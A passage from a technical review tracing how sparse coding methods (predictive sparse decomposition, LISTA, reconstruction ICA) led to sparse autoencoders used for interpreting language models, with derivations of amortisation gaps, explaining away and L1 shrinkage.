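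Ranzato and colleagues also considered an ordinary autoencoder, in which the code z must equal the encoder's output and training adjusts only the weights. This failed because the sparsifying function is nearly flat for most inputs, so almost no gradient reached the encoder. They suspected that treating the codes as free variables made the minimisation better conditioned.

A year later, *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks* (Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun, 2007) added a logarithmic penalty on the code, applied after a logistic function and similar to the penalty Olshausen and Field used for their published dictionary. The loss now contained a reconstruction error, a sparsity penalty and a code prediction error, but still no L1 norm of the code.

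### Predictive sparse decomposition

Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, used the L1 norm as the sparsity penalty. Their method, predictive sparse decomposition, minimises

‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁ + α‖z − f(x)‖₂²

summed over the data. The variables are the dictionary, the encoder's parameters and a free code z for every patch. The encoder is f(x) = G·tanh(Wx + b), where tanh is an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, and G rescales each output separately.

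The weight α determines how close the method is to sparse coding or to an autoencoder. At α = 0, the encoder has no influence on the codes or the dictionary, and the method is L1 sparse coding with an encoder fitted separately. As α goes to infinity, the penalty on the difference between z and f(x) forces them to be equal, and the method becomes an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on its code. For values in between, each code is a compromise between the L1 solution and the encoder's prediction.

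Kavukcuoglu and colleagues set α to 1 in all their published experiments. They mention other experiments in which the autoencoder limit gave good codes when the number of atoms was close to the number of input dimensions, and a finite α gave better features when the dictionary was highly overcomplete. They published no figures for this comparison, but it is an early sign that the two methods diverge for overcomplete dictionaries, the kind later used on language models.

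The review *Representation Learning* (2012) interprets the third term as a regulariser that forces the codes to be nearly computable by a smooth encoder. Exact L1 codes lack this property because their slope can change abruptly as x changes. If several dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well, the term also makes training favour one whose codes are easy to predict.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues compared the encoder's output with exact L1 codes on 20,000 patches, using 64 atoms. The signal-to-noise ratio was 3.1 decibels, so the squared error was about half the squared size of the exact codes. An encoder trained separately to imitate the exact codes did barely better, at 3.2 decibels, which suggests that the main limitation was the form of the encoder rather than the joint training. The encoder's prediction was only one influence on the codes that minimised the full loss, but these codes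 still had a squared error of about 30 per cent relative to the exact codes.

The inaccurate codes nevertheless worked well for recognition. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects in 101 categories, a classifier using the encoder's output reached 53 per cent accuracy. This was higher than with exact codes of the same measured sparsity, and the encoder was over 800 times faster at the best setting. One possible reason for the higher accuracy is that the encoder's codes were more stable. Between successive frames of a video, their coefficients switched between negative, zero and positive less often than the exact ones. On handwritten digits, the encoder's codes gave the worst reconstructions of the four methods tested but the best classification. Good classification is therefore weak evidence that a code is close to the sparse coding solution.

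### LISTA

In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010), Gregor and LeCun identified two faults in the tanh encoder. First, tanh is steep near zero, so the encoder rarely produces values close to zero. Second, the encoder computes each coefficient without using the others. Suppose two atoms represent edges at nearly the same angle, and a patch contains an edge matching one of them. An exact code can use the matching atom and leave the other at zero because the first already accounts for the edge, an effect known as explaining away. A single-layer encoder activates both almost equally.

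ISTA has this ability, because each iteration works on what the current code leaves unexplained. Its four steps combine into one formula:

z⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = h(Wx + Sz⁽ᵗ⁾), with W = ηDᵀ and S = I − ηDᵀD

Here I is the identity matrix and h is soft thresholding by ηλ. The entry of S for two different atoms is −η times their dot product, so an active atom lowers the next coefficient of any atom that points in a similar direction.

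Gregor and LeCun's method, learned ISTA or LISTA, keeps this formula but fixes the number of iterations in advance and learns W, S and the thresholds from data. They first learned a dictionary by ordinary sparse coding and held it fixed. They then computed exact codes for training patches and trained the network to minimise the squared difference between its output and those codes. A LISTA network therefore learns to imitate solutions of the L1 problem, and its training loss contains neither the reconstruction error nor the L1 norm. On 10 × 10 image patches, the squared errors in the codes were as follows:

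| Atoms | One layer, tanh | One layer, soft thresholding | LISTA, 1 iteration | LISTA, 3 iterations | LISTA, 7 iterations | FISTA, 1 iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6 | 3.29 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 21 |
| 400 | 10.7 | 4.82 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 | 22 |

Replacing tanh with soft thresholding more than halved the error, and adding one round of interaction between coefficients roughly halved it again. FISTA needed 18 iterations with 100 atoms, and 35 with 400, to match one iteration of LISTA. Each trained encoder had a larger error with the larger dictionary, but the errors are not scaled by the size of the codes, so they are not strictly comparable between the two dictionaries.

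Moreau and Bruna (2016) observe that ISTA and FISTA are generic methods that do not use the structure of the particular problem or the distribution of the inputs. LISTA is faster because it specialises in inputs like those in its training data. Gregor and LeCun warn that running the network for more iterations than it was trained for is not guaranteed to reach the exact code.

They also tested classification of handwritten digits, using a related network based on a solver that updates one coefficient at a time. On whole digits, the error was 2.65 per cent with a single-layer encoder, 2.32 per cent after ten learned iterations and 2.15 per cent with exact codes. More accurate codes gave lower error here, unlike on Caltech-101.

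### Reconstruction ICA

Le, Karpenko and colleagues (2011), in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, looked for a formal connection between sparse coding, autoencoders and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA learns a matrix W for which the outputs Wx are sparse, and it requires the rows of W to be at right angles and of length one. This prevents the rows from becoming zero or copying one another, but it also limits the number of features to the number of dimensions. Le and colleagues replaced the requirement with a reconstruction error:

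minimise Σ ( μ‖WᵀWx − x‖₂² + Σⱼ g(wⱼ·x) ) over W

The weight μ controls the importance of reconstruction, wⱼ is row j of W, and g(u) = log cosh(u) is a smooth approximation to |u|. This is a linear autoencoder with encoder W and decoder Wᵀ.

They proved that the reconstruction cost can replace the orthonormality requirement when the data are whitened, meaning that the entries of x have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated. The reconstruction error is ‖(WᵀW − I)x‖₂². For whitened data, its average equals the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, because the cross terms average to zero. This sum differs only by a constant from the sum of the squared entries of WWᵀ − I, which measures how far the rows of W are from orthonormal. So when there are no more features than dimensions, letting the weight μ on the reconstruction error go to infinity gives ordinary ICA.

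Their equivalence with autoencoders and sparse coding requires further conditions. The autoencoder must share its weights between encoder and decoder, have a linear activation and no biases, and use the penalty g. Sparse coding must set its code to Wx and drop the limit on the length of its atoms. All three methods then minimise the same expression. But setting the code to Wx removes the free codes that distinguish sparse coding from an autoencoder, so the result does not show whether an encoder can produce the codes that sparse coding would choose. A linear encoder generally can't, and Kavukcuoglu and colleagues had already noted that overcomplete sparse codes require a non-linear one.

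Reconstruction ICA learned six times as many features as dimensions in about an hour, compared with two days for an earlier overcomplete version of ICA. Its features gave 52.9 per cent accuracy on the image benchmark STL-10, the best result at the time.

### The sparse autoencoder of 2011

The name "sparse autoencoder" did not yet imply an L1 penalty. In his Stanford lecture notes, Ng (2011), in *Sparse autoencoder*, penalised the average activation of each hidden unit. If ρ̂ⱼ is unit j's average activation over the training data and ρ is a small target, the penalty for the unit is

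ρ·log(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ)·log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two on-or-off variables with probabilities ρ and ρ̂ⱼ of being on. Lecture slides by Bunescu use a target of ρ = 0.05.

For non-negative codes, the L1 penalty, like the KL penalty in Ng's sparse autoencoder, depends only on each unit's average activation ρ̂ⱼ, since the activations over N inputs sum to N·Σρ̂ⱼ. But the L1 penalty decreases steadily as the average falls to zero, while the KL penalty is lowest at a target average. With a target of 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.094 at an average of 0.2, zero at 0.05 and 0.041 at 0.01, so it pushes rarely active units to become more active. Ng's hidden units also used a sigmoid function, whose output is never exactly zero. His autoencoder therefore had a different objective from L1 sparse coding, although both promote sparse activity. Other autoencoders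 of the period did use L1, and Le and colleagues list the two penalties as alternatives.

### The exact relation between the two problems

Consider an autoencoder with an L1 penalty and the ReLU encoder f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b). Let Z be the collection of codes for all the data, and write the sparse coding objective as

J(D, Z) = Σ ( ½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁ )

A ReLU cannot produce negative numbers, so a fair comparison also requires non-negative codes in sparse coding. Atoms have length one in both problems. Let f(X) be the collection of codes that the encoder produces for the data. The two minimum values are:

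sparse coding: J_SC = min J(D, Z) over D and all Z ≥ 0

autoencoder: J_SAE = min J(D, f(X)) over D, W and b

All the codes f(X) that the encoder can produce are among the codes Z that sparse coding can choose. The autoencoder therefore minimises the same function over a smaller set, so J_SAE is never below J_SC. The two are equal only if, for some optimal dictionary, a single W and b can produce optimal codes for all the data. O'Neill and colleagues later proved that this is impossible in general for sparse data with more features than dimensions.

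The restriction on the codes can also affect the dictionary. For any dictionary and encoder,

J(D, f(X)) = min J(D, Z) over Z + amortisation gap

where the amortisation gap is the extra cost of using the encoder's codes in place of the best ones for that dictionary. Sparse coding chooses D to minimise the first term alone, but an autoencoder minimises the sum. Suppose that dictionary A has a sparse coding cost of 10 and a gap of 3, while dictionary B has a cost of 11 and a gap of 1. Sparse coding prefers A, at 10 against 11, and the autoencoder prefers B, at 12 against 13. Solving the L1 problem exactly after training would remove the gap for B but would not recover A.

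Predictive sparse decomposition lies between these two problems. It adds (α/2)·Σ‖z − f(x)‖₂² to J and minimises over D, Z, W and b. At α = 0, the minimum is J_SC. As α increases, the minimum moves towards J_SAE. It cannot fall, because the added term is never negative, and it cannot exceed J_SAE, because choosing z = f(x) makes that term zero.

Both methods can use Olshausen and Field's dictionary update, which holds the codes fixed and moves atom dⱼ in the direction

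Σ zⱼr, where r is the residual x − Dz

In sparse coding, the optimal codes depend on D, but this adds nothing to the gradient with respect to D because a small change in an optimal code does not change J to first order. In an autoencoder with separate encoder and decoder weights, the codes do not depend on D. The gradient formula is therefore the same, but sparse coding evaluates it at the optimal codes and the autoencoder at f(x). If the encoder shares the decoder's weights, changing D also changes the codes, which adds a term to the gradient.

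The conditions on the codes differ more. An exact code satisfies dⱼ·r = λ for every active atom on every input. In an autoencoder, increasing the bias bⱼ slightly raises zⱼ by the same amount on all inputs where feature j is active. At a minimum, the effects of this change on J must cancel:

Σ (λ − dⱼ·r) = 0, summed over the inputs where feature j is active

The autoencoder therefore satisfies the sparse coding condition only on average, so a coefficient may be too large on one input and too small on another. The same calculation for the encoder weights shows that these deviations must have no linear relationship with x across the active inputs, because W could otherwise correct them. For inactive features, sparse coding requires dⱼ·r to be at most λ. Autoencoder training doesn't require this, because the ReLU passes no gradient to W or b on inputs where the feature is inactive. An encoder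 can therefore miss a feature on some inputs without training directly correcting the error.

### A ReLU layer as one step of ISTA

An ISTA iteration that starts from a code of zero has x itself as its residual. With non-negative codes, its result is

z = ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ)

This is a ReLU encoder whose weights are the transposed dictionary scaled by η (W = ηDᵀ) and whose biases all equal −ηλ. The negative bias comes from the L1 penalty. A weak match between the input and an atom produces a negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero. The transposed weights may explain why the encoder and decoder filters in the 2006 experiment came out nearly identical.

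Computer vision researchers already used this formula with η = 1 as a quick way to encode images. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, separated learning a dictionary from encoding new inputs with it, and used soft thresholding as one of their encoding methods. Johnson and Corcoran (2013), in *Switched linear coding with rectified linear autoencoders*, pointed out that soft thresholding is equivalent to a ReLU autoencoder with shared weights and the same bias for every unit. An autoencoder with separate weights is more flexible, because W can differ from Dᵀ and each feature can have its own bias. But as Johnson and Corcoran note, it still assumes that a linear map followed by a fixed non-linearity can give the best coefficients.

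If the atoms are orthonormal, meaning at right angles and of length one, the step size can be 1 and the first step is already exact. With overlapping atoms, an exact code has to satisfy an equation with an additional term. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general form of this equation. For atoms of length one and data without an offset, it is

zⱼ = ReLU( dⱼ·x − λ − Σ (dⱼ·dₖ)zₖ ), summed over all atoms k other than j

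The sum is the explaining away that a one-pass encoder lacks. It reduces an atom's coefficient whenever active atoms with similar directions already account for part of the match. The three-atom example, with x = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 0.1, shows its effect:

| Atom | dⱼ·x | dⱼ·x − λ | Sum over other atoms | Exact zⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0 |
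| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Without the sum, all three atoms would be active. The code (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) would give an objective of 0.499, barely below the 0.500 for a code of zeros. The first ISTA step, with a step size of ½, gives a much lower objective but also activates all three atoms.

These differences also change the dictionary update. With the exact code, this input moves only atom 3, the only one it uses. With the one-step code, the residual is (0.08, 0.09) and all three atoms move towards it. A trained encoder can do better than this ISTA step by learning different weights. For example, it could raise the thresholds of atoms 1 and 2, but that would also make them less active on inputs that do contain them.

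An orthonormal dictionary can have at most n atoms. Dorrell mentions a slightly wider case, in which no two atoms have a positive dot product, which allows at most 2n. Pairs of opposite atoms along orthogonal axes reach that limit, and ReLU(Dᵀx − λ) is exact for them too, because at most one atom in each pair can be active. Most of the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues had far more than 2n atoms, which means that many of their atoms must have positive dot products with other atoms.

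### The scaling loophole

Without a limit on atom length, lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients could make the L1 penalty arbitrarily small. The objective would then approach the reconstruction error alone and have no minimum that balances reconstruction against sparsity.

Adding an encoder does not stop a model from lowering the L1 penalty by shrinking its coefficients and enlarging the decoder's atoms to compensate. Dividing feature j's encoder weights and bias by a number c greater than 1 also divides its output by c, because a ReLU scales in proportion to its input. Ranzato and colleagues (2007) described the result in practice: the code units become tiny and the decoder's filters grow without bound, so the loss decreases while training fails. They addressed this by making the encoder and decoder share weights, so that longer atoms produce larger coefficients, which spoil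 the reconstruction. Ng's KL penalty avoids the problem because it increases once the average activation falls below its target.

For an L1 penalty, one standard cure is to fix every atom's length at one, as Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did by rescaling the atoms after each update. A limit of at most one has the same effect at the optimum, since lengthening a shorter atom that is in use would reduce the penalty. The other cure leaves the lengths free but weights the penalty by them:

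½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ·Σⱼ ‖dⱼ‖₂|zⱼ|

If the L1 penalty weights each coefficient by the length of its atom, multiplying an atom by c and dividing its coefficients by c doesn't change the penalty. This weighting is equivalent to fixing the atoms at unit length. Any solution with free lengths can be converted to one with unit-length atoms by dividing each atom by its length and multiplying its coefficients by that length. The reconstruction stays the same, and the weighted penalty becomes the ordinary L1 penalty of the new code. Both versions therefore have the same minimum value, and their solutions are the same up to scale. This also holds for a ReLU autoencoder, because multiplying a feature's encoder weights and bias by the length of its atom multiplies its coefficients by that length.

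Dorrell uses this equivalence to interpret a change in practice at the AI company Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues fixed the atom lengths at one in 2023, and Templeton and colleagues switched to the weighted penalty in 2024 and reported better results. Since the optimal solutions are the same, the improvement must have come from easier optimisation. To compare activation strengths or L1 norms between the two versions, one first has to multiply each coefficient by its atom's length.

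## From sparse coding to autoencoders in language models, 2018–2023

Several early studies of language data used sparse coding and computed the codes with K-SVD or FISTA. Work on language models in 2022 and 2023 used trained encoders instead.

### Word embeddings

A word embedding is a vector that represents a word, learned from the words that often appear near it. Each word gets one vector, even if it has several senses, as "tie" does (a piece of clothing, a drawn match or an act of fastening). Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (journal version 2018), argued that the vector of such a word is approximately a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word. In their model of text, the weight of a sense is its share of the word's occurrences.

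To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial words with two senses each and learned vectors for them. They compared these vectors with the predicted averages using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. For the standard embedding method GloVe, the average similarity was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and still 0.77 with 30,000, which covered about 90 per cent of the vocabulary.

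The vector for "tie" alone does not reveal its senses, because infinitely many sets of vectors have the same weighted average. Arora and colleagues therefore made all words share one dictionary. They used K-SVD to learn roughly 2,000 atoms from 300-dimensional embeddings and allowed each word at most five, which is an L0 limit. The five atoms for "tie" correspond to clothing, sports leagues, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singing. The last is a mistake, and the fifth atom was often wrong for other words too. With a higher limit, the algorithm tended to add atoms with coefficients too small to distinguish from noise. K-SVD allows coefficients of either sign, but most were non-negative, and later studies required them all to be.

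Arora and colleagues also checked whether the dictionary depended on the random start. A large fraction of the atoms from one run had a close match in another, and merging the two dictionaries gave one of about the same size. They discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless. In another test, a program picked out a word's true senses from 20 candidates. When it chose four per word, 65 per cent of its choices were right and it found 75 per cent of the true senses, which is about as well as non-native English speakers did. The program used the full word vector as well as the atoms, so this result does not measure the quality of the atoms alone.

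Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, objected to a fixed limit on the number of components per word because words differ in how many they have. They note that Subramanian and colleagues had trained an autoencoder with such a limit in 2018, using word vectors as input. Zhang and colleagues instead used non-negative sparse coding and computed the codes with FISTA. Adding four times the "female" atom to the vector for "king" gave a point whose nearest word was "queen". They could not find a meaning for somewhat under 10 per cent of the atoms.

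### Transformer layers

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. The team used no encoder, although it included Olshausen, who had helped introduce sparse coding, and LeCun, whose group had trained the early encoders. BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind most modern language models. At each layer, it has a 768-dimensional activation vector for each word that depends on the rest of the sentence. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a direction can persist through many layers. Yun and colleagues therefore learned a single overcomplete dictionary for all layers.

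Their codes minimised exactly the L1 sparse coding objective stated earlier, with non-negative coefficients and atoms of length at most one. They tried values of λ from 0.03 to 3 and chose 0.27. FISTA ran for 1,000 iterations on each batch, although 300 were usually enough. The dictionary update gave less weight to frequent words so that words like "the" would not dominate it. The coding step and the dictionary update therefore minimised slightly different functions.

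One atom came to represent "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". At the input, its coefficient was no higher for the verb than for other uses of "left", but by layer 4 the coefficient separated the two uses almost completely. A classifier using only this coefficient identified the verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained for grammatical tagging. This is a strong result for a single coefficient, but it concerns one word and one selected atom, and the classifier needed labelled examples to set its threshold.

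Other atoms responded to patterns. One matched measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". This pattern accounted for none of the atom's 200 strongest activations at layers 4 and 6, but for 64.5 per cent at layer 8 and 95.5 per cent at layer 10. Another atom responded to runs of adjectives. Its coefficient was 9.5 for one sentence, 9.2 with different adjectives, 6.2 with neutral ones such as "electronic", and zero for an unrelated sentence. These tests show what activates an atom, but Yun and colleagues did not test whether BERT's output depends on it.

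### Recovering known features

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether a simple ReLU autoencoder could find the features in a network's activations. Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, they first tested it on artificial data:

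1. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions to serve as the true features.
2. For each data vector, they switched on a small random subset of the features. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.
3. They gave each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1 and added up the results.

The autoencoder had the ReLU encoder described earlier and decoder atoms of length one. Its loss was the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, and nothing in it rewarded finding the true features. Sharkey and colleagues measured recovery by the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. For each true feature g, this takes the cosine similarity with the closest learned atom d, and then averages over all m true features:

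MMCS = (1/m) Σ max cos(d, g), with the maximum over d and the sum over g

A value of 1 means that every true feature has an exact match. A dictionary of 512 random atoms would score about 0.2.

When the dictionary had as many atoms as there were true features, the autoencoder recovered the features best with L1 coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.3. With smaller coefficients, it could reconstruct the data well using the wrong atoms, and with larger ones, too few atoms were active. At a coefficient of 0.1, dictionaries with one to eight times as many atoms as true features recovered almost all of the features.

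These coefficients are not directly comparable with λ. Sharkey later explained that the L1 term had been divided by the number of atoms, a choice he regretted. The same coefficient therefore penalizes each activation one-eighth as much when the dictionary is eight times as large. This probably explains at least part of why larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients.

The recovery surprised Sharkey and colleagues because the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction and small coefficients. They thought an autoencoder might achieve both while learning atoms unlike the true features. They knew of a proof that L1 minimisation can recover sparse combinations of features. But such proofs, like the compressed sensing results above, assume a known dictionary and an exact solver, and the autoencoder had neither.

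MMCS depends only on the atoms that best match each true feature, so a dictionary of 4,096 atoms can score 1 even if 3,584 of them are spurious. A high score for an oversized dictionary therefore shows that the true features are present, but not which atoms they are. MMCS also compares only directions, not codes, so an autoencoder could learn the right dictionary and still activate the wrong atoms on many inputs.

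Other researchers soon confirmed the basic result. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reproduced it with public code and mentions two further replications, one by Bricken at Anthropic. But the result depends on the artificial data. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), autoencoders learned atoms for combinations of features rather than for individual features, whatever the L1 coefficient. The L1 norm can favour this outcome, as it favoured the diagonal arrow over the right and up arrows in the earlier example. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) judge the usual synthetic tests too small and unrealistic to be meaningful, and offer a larger benchmark whose features are correlated and form hierarchies.

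Sharkey and colleagues then trained autoencoders on a small six-layer language model. Because the model's true features were unknown, they relied on indirect signs that had accompanied good recovery in the artificial data. One sign was that dead features, which never activate, appeared once the dictionary became too large. Another was close agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that incorrect dictionaries would be unlikely to agree, since a dictionary can be wrong in many different ways and only one is correct.

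The results for the language model were different. In the layer that Sharkey and colleagues present as typical, even the largest dictionaries had no dead features, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different atoms. They took the lack of dead features as very weak evidence that the model, whose activations had 256 dimensions, held more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure, because many readers had made too much of it, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

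### Autoencoders on language models

Two teams developed the method further in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a team that included Sharkey, studied the public models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They mainly used the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer of their own. The author of *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), who belonged to the first team, lists the main differences:

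| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the language model | 6 and 24 | 1 |
| Activation vectors | Residual stream, 512 or 1,024 dimensions | 512 neurons, after their ReLU |
| Encoder weights | Same as the decoder's | Separate |
| Training data for the autoencoder | About 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
| Dead features | Left alone | Reset during training |

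A token is a word or part of a word, and each token gives one activation vector. Both teams minimised a reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, with atoms of length one.

With shared weights and atoms of length one, the encoder of Cunningham and colleagues is the single ISTA step described earlier, with a step size of 1 and a learned threshold for each feature. With separate weights, as Ewart pointed out in a comment on the comparison, an encoder can also compute the match with one atom minus the match with another. This form of explaining away is limited because the subtraction is the same for every input. Cunningham and colleagues chose shared weights partly because each feature then has a single direction to interpret. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream but some loss on neuron activations.

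They measured interpretability automatically. A language model reads examples of text that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 responds to the letter "W" and words that begin with it. The feature that scored −0.11 had a vague description, "actions performed by a subject or object".

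Cunningham and colleagues compared average interpretability scores for 150 features from each of several methods. In the early layers of the residual stream, the autoencoder's features scored far higher than individual neurons, random directions, principal components and ICA components. This advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the autoencoder's features scored about the same as ICA's, and in the final layer they barely improved on the baselines. Features in later layers may be worse, or they may just be harder to describe from the input text, since many are best explained by their effect on the output. None of the baselines was classical sparse coding, so the comparison does not show whether a trained encoder is better or worse than an exact solver.

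A second experiment tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. Pythia-410M completed sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the earlier text determines the name that should follow. Cunningham and colleagues replaced selected feature coefficients with those from a sentence containing a different name, and measured how close the output came to that sentence's output. Replacing features achieved a given change with fewer and smaller edits than replacing principal components. An autoencoder trained with no L1 penalty lacked this advantage, so the advantage came from sparsity and not from the autoencoder design alone. However, a stronger penalty made reconstruction worse and left the output further from the target, even after many features were replaced.

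Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 atoms. One of the features they examined most thoroughly responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature were. This proportion rose from 25 per cent for the weakest activations to 98 per cent for activations above 5. The feature also missed some Arabic tokens, such as some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active. This division of one concept among several atoms is an example of feature splitting.

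Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce Arabic text. The autoencoder was trained only on the model's activations, not its outputs, so these effects are independent evidence that the feature plays a role in the model. An autoencoder trained on a second transformer, which differed only in its random seed, had a feature whose activations correlated with those of the Arabic feature at 0.91. Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic feature partly because its meaning is easy to check by computer, so it shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

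"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) found no single number that measured how well a dictionary worked. The value of the training objective was not enough, so the paper also relied on reading examples, counting active features, measuring how often they fired, and testing on artificial data.

### Why an autoencoder and not a classical solver?

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary learning methods before settling on an autoencoder. One reason they give is that an autoencoder can train on billions of vectors, and more training data gave features that seemed sharper and easier to interpret.

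Yun and colleagues used exact inference to compute codes for 200,000 batches of 200 vectors, or 40 million L1 problems, in about two days on one graphics card. At that rate, 8 billion vectors would take about 400 days, though the true figure would depend on the number of atoms, the hardware and the accuracy required, and many cards could share the work. Exact inference therefore required a lot of computation but was possible. One pass over a dataset of 10 million tokens, like that of Cunningham and colleagues, would take about half a day. Scale is a good practical reason to use an encoder, but it has no bearing on whether the encoder's codes are the right ones.

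The other reason was that Bricken and colleagues worried iterative methods might be "too strong", meaning that they could find features in the activations that the model itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder resembles a layer of the model, so they expected it to be about as good as the model at reading features out of superposition. If they are right, a less accurate solution to the L1 problem may describe the network better. The argument combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

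Bricken and colleagues argue that an iterative solver can read features that a single layer cannot. This is well supported. The width results of Garg and colleagues imply that some layers are wide enough for L1 decoding but too narrow for linear probes, and Gregor and LeCun found that one-layer encoders approximate exact codes poorly. Bricken and colleagues give a weaker reason, that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard and so a network certainly cannot be doing it. The hardness result applies to minimising L0, whereas FISTA solves the much easier L1 problem.

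The argument also assumes that the network is no better at reading features than a one-pass encoder. This is very plausible for the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Its 512 neurons are followed only by a linear map, a normalisation step and another linear map to the output, which cannot implement an iterative solver. The autoencoder's encoder, with its own ReLU and threshold for each feature, is arguably stronger than the rest of this model. In a deep model, a few layers can in principle carry out several steps of a solver, as LISTA does, so a one-pass encoder might be weaker than the layers that read the activations. Whether trained language models do anything like this is an empirical question.

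An autoencoder could detect patterns in the activations that the language model never uses, even though the two have similar architectures. The largest autoencoder had 131,072 hidden units, while the layer it decomposed had 512, and its encoder learned to reconstruct activations rather than predict text. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, so they tested how features affect the output. The same test would work for features from FISTA, so one could find features with a strong solver and then discard those that have no effect.

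Finally, a feature that the model cannot read can still matter to it, contrary to the argument, because a model can use a direction without measuring its coefficient. In the one-layer model, the output depends approximately linearly on the sum of all the terms zⱼdⱼ, so each term contributes even if the atoms overlap too much for any linear probe to isolate zⱼ. Such a feature could be part of a correct explanation of the output. The choice also depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to know what information a layer contains has less reason to exclude features that later layers cannot read.

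A direct test would compare an exact solver with an encoder at the same sparsity and examine the features that only the solver finds. The worry would gain support if probes restricted to one layer could not recover these features, changing them affected the output no more than random changes of the same size, and they did not reappear in a second model. It would lose support if changing them affected the output in ways that matched their meaning.

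The evidence available in 2023 was much less direct. Ewart wrote that Anthropic had found dictionaries based on FISTA to work less well than autoencoders, even though they reconstructed the activations better at the same sparsity. This fits the worry, but the remark is second-hand and gives no figures. Bricken and colleagues also reported serious overfitting with standard dictionary learning methods, which could have made the features worse even if the model could read all of them. However, Yun and colleagues had obtained interpretable features from BERT with FISTA, so exact inference can produce interpretable features, although their study did not examine which of them BERT could read. Tests of stronger encoders on language models came in 2024 and later.

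## The cost of the L1 penalty and its replacements, 2024–2026

The L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so it distorts an autoencoder's codes even when the encoder minimizes the objective exactly. Statisticians have known about this shrinkage in the lasso, which has the same objective, since 1996. From 2024, new SAE designs restricted the L1 penalty to part of the encoder or dropped it.

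### How far an L1 code shrinks

In a non-negative L1 code, every active atom satisfies dⱼ·r = λ. If only one atom is active and it has length one, this gives soft thresholding, z = d·x − λ, so the coefficient is too small by λ however strong the feature is.

With several active atoms, the amount depends on how they overlap. Let A be the matrix of active atoms and 1 a vector of ones. Solving the conditions together gives

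z = (least-squares coefficients for the same atoms) − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹1

If the atoms are at right angles, each coefficient shrinks by λ. If two atoms have dot product c, their coefficients each shrink by λ/(1 + c), which is 0.56λ for c = 0.8 and 2λ for c = −0.5. With three atoms, a coefficient can even grow. For example, if atoms 1 and 2 are at right angles and atom 3 has a dot product of 0.6 with both, the coefficients of atoms 1 and 2 shrink by 1.43λ each, while that of atom 3 grows by 0.71λ. The sum of the coefficients always falls, but the penalty also moves weight towards atoms that overlap with many others, so no single correction factor can undo its effect.

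Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measure overall shrinkage by a number γ, chosen so that dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the smallest squared error. A γ of 1 means no shrinkage. For L1 codes, the optimality conditions determine γ. Multiplying each condition by zⱼ and adding them up gives Dz·r = λ‖z‖₁, and therefore

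γ = Σ‖Dz‖₂² / (Σ‖Dz‖₂² + λΣ‖z‖₁)

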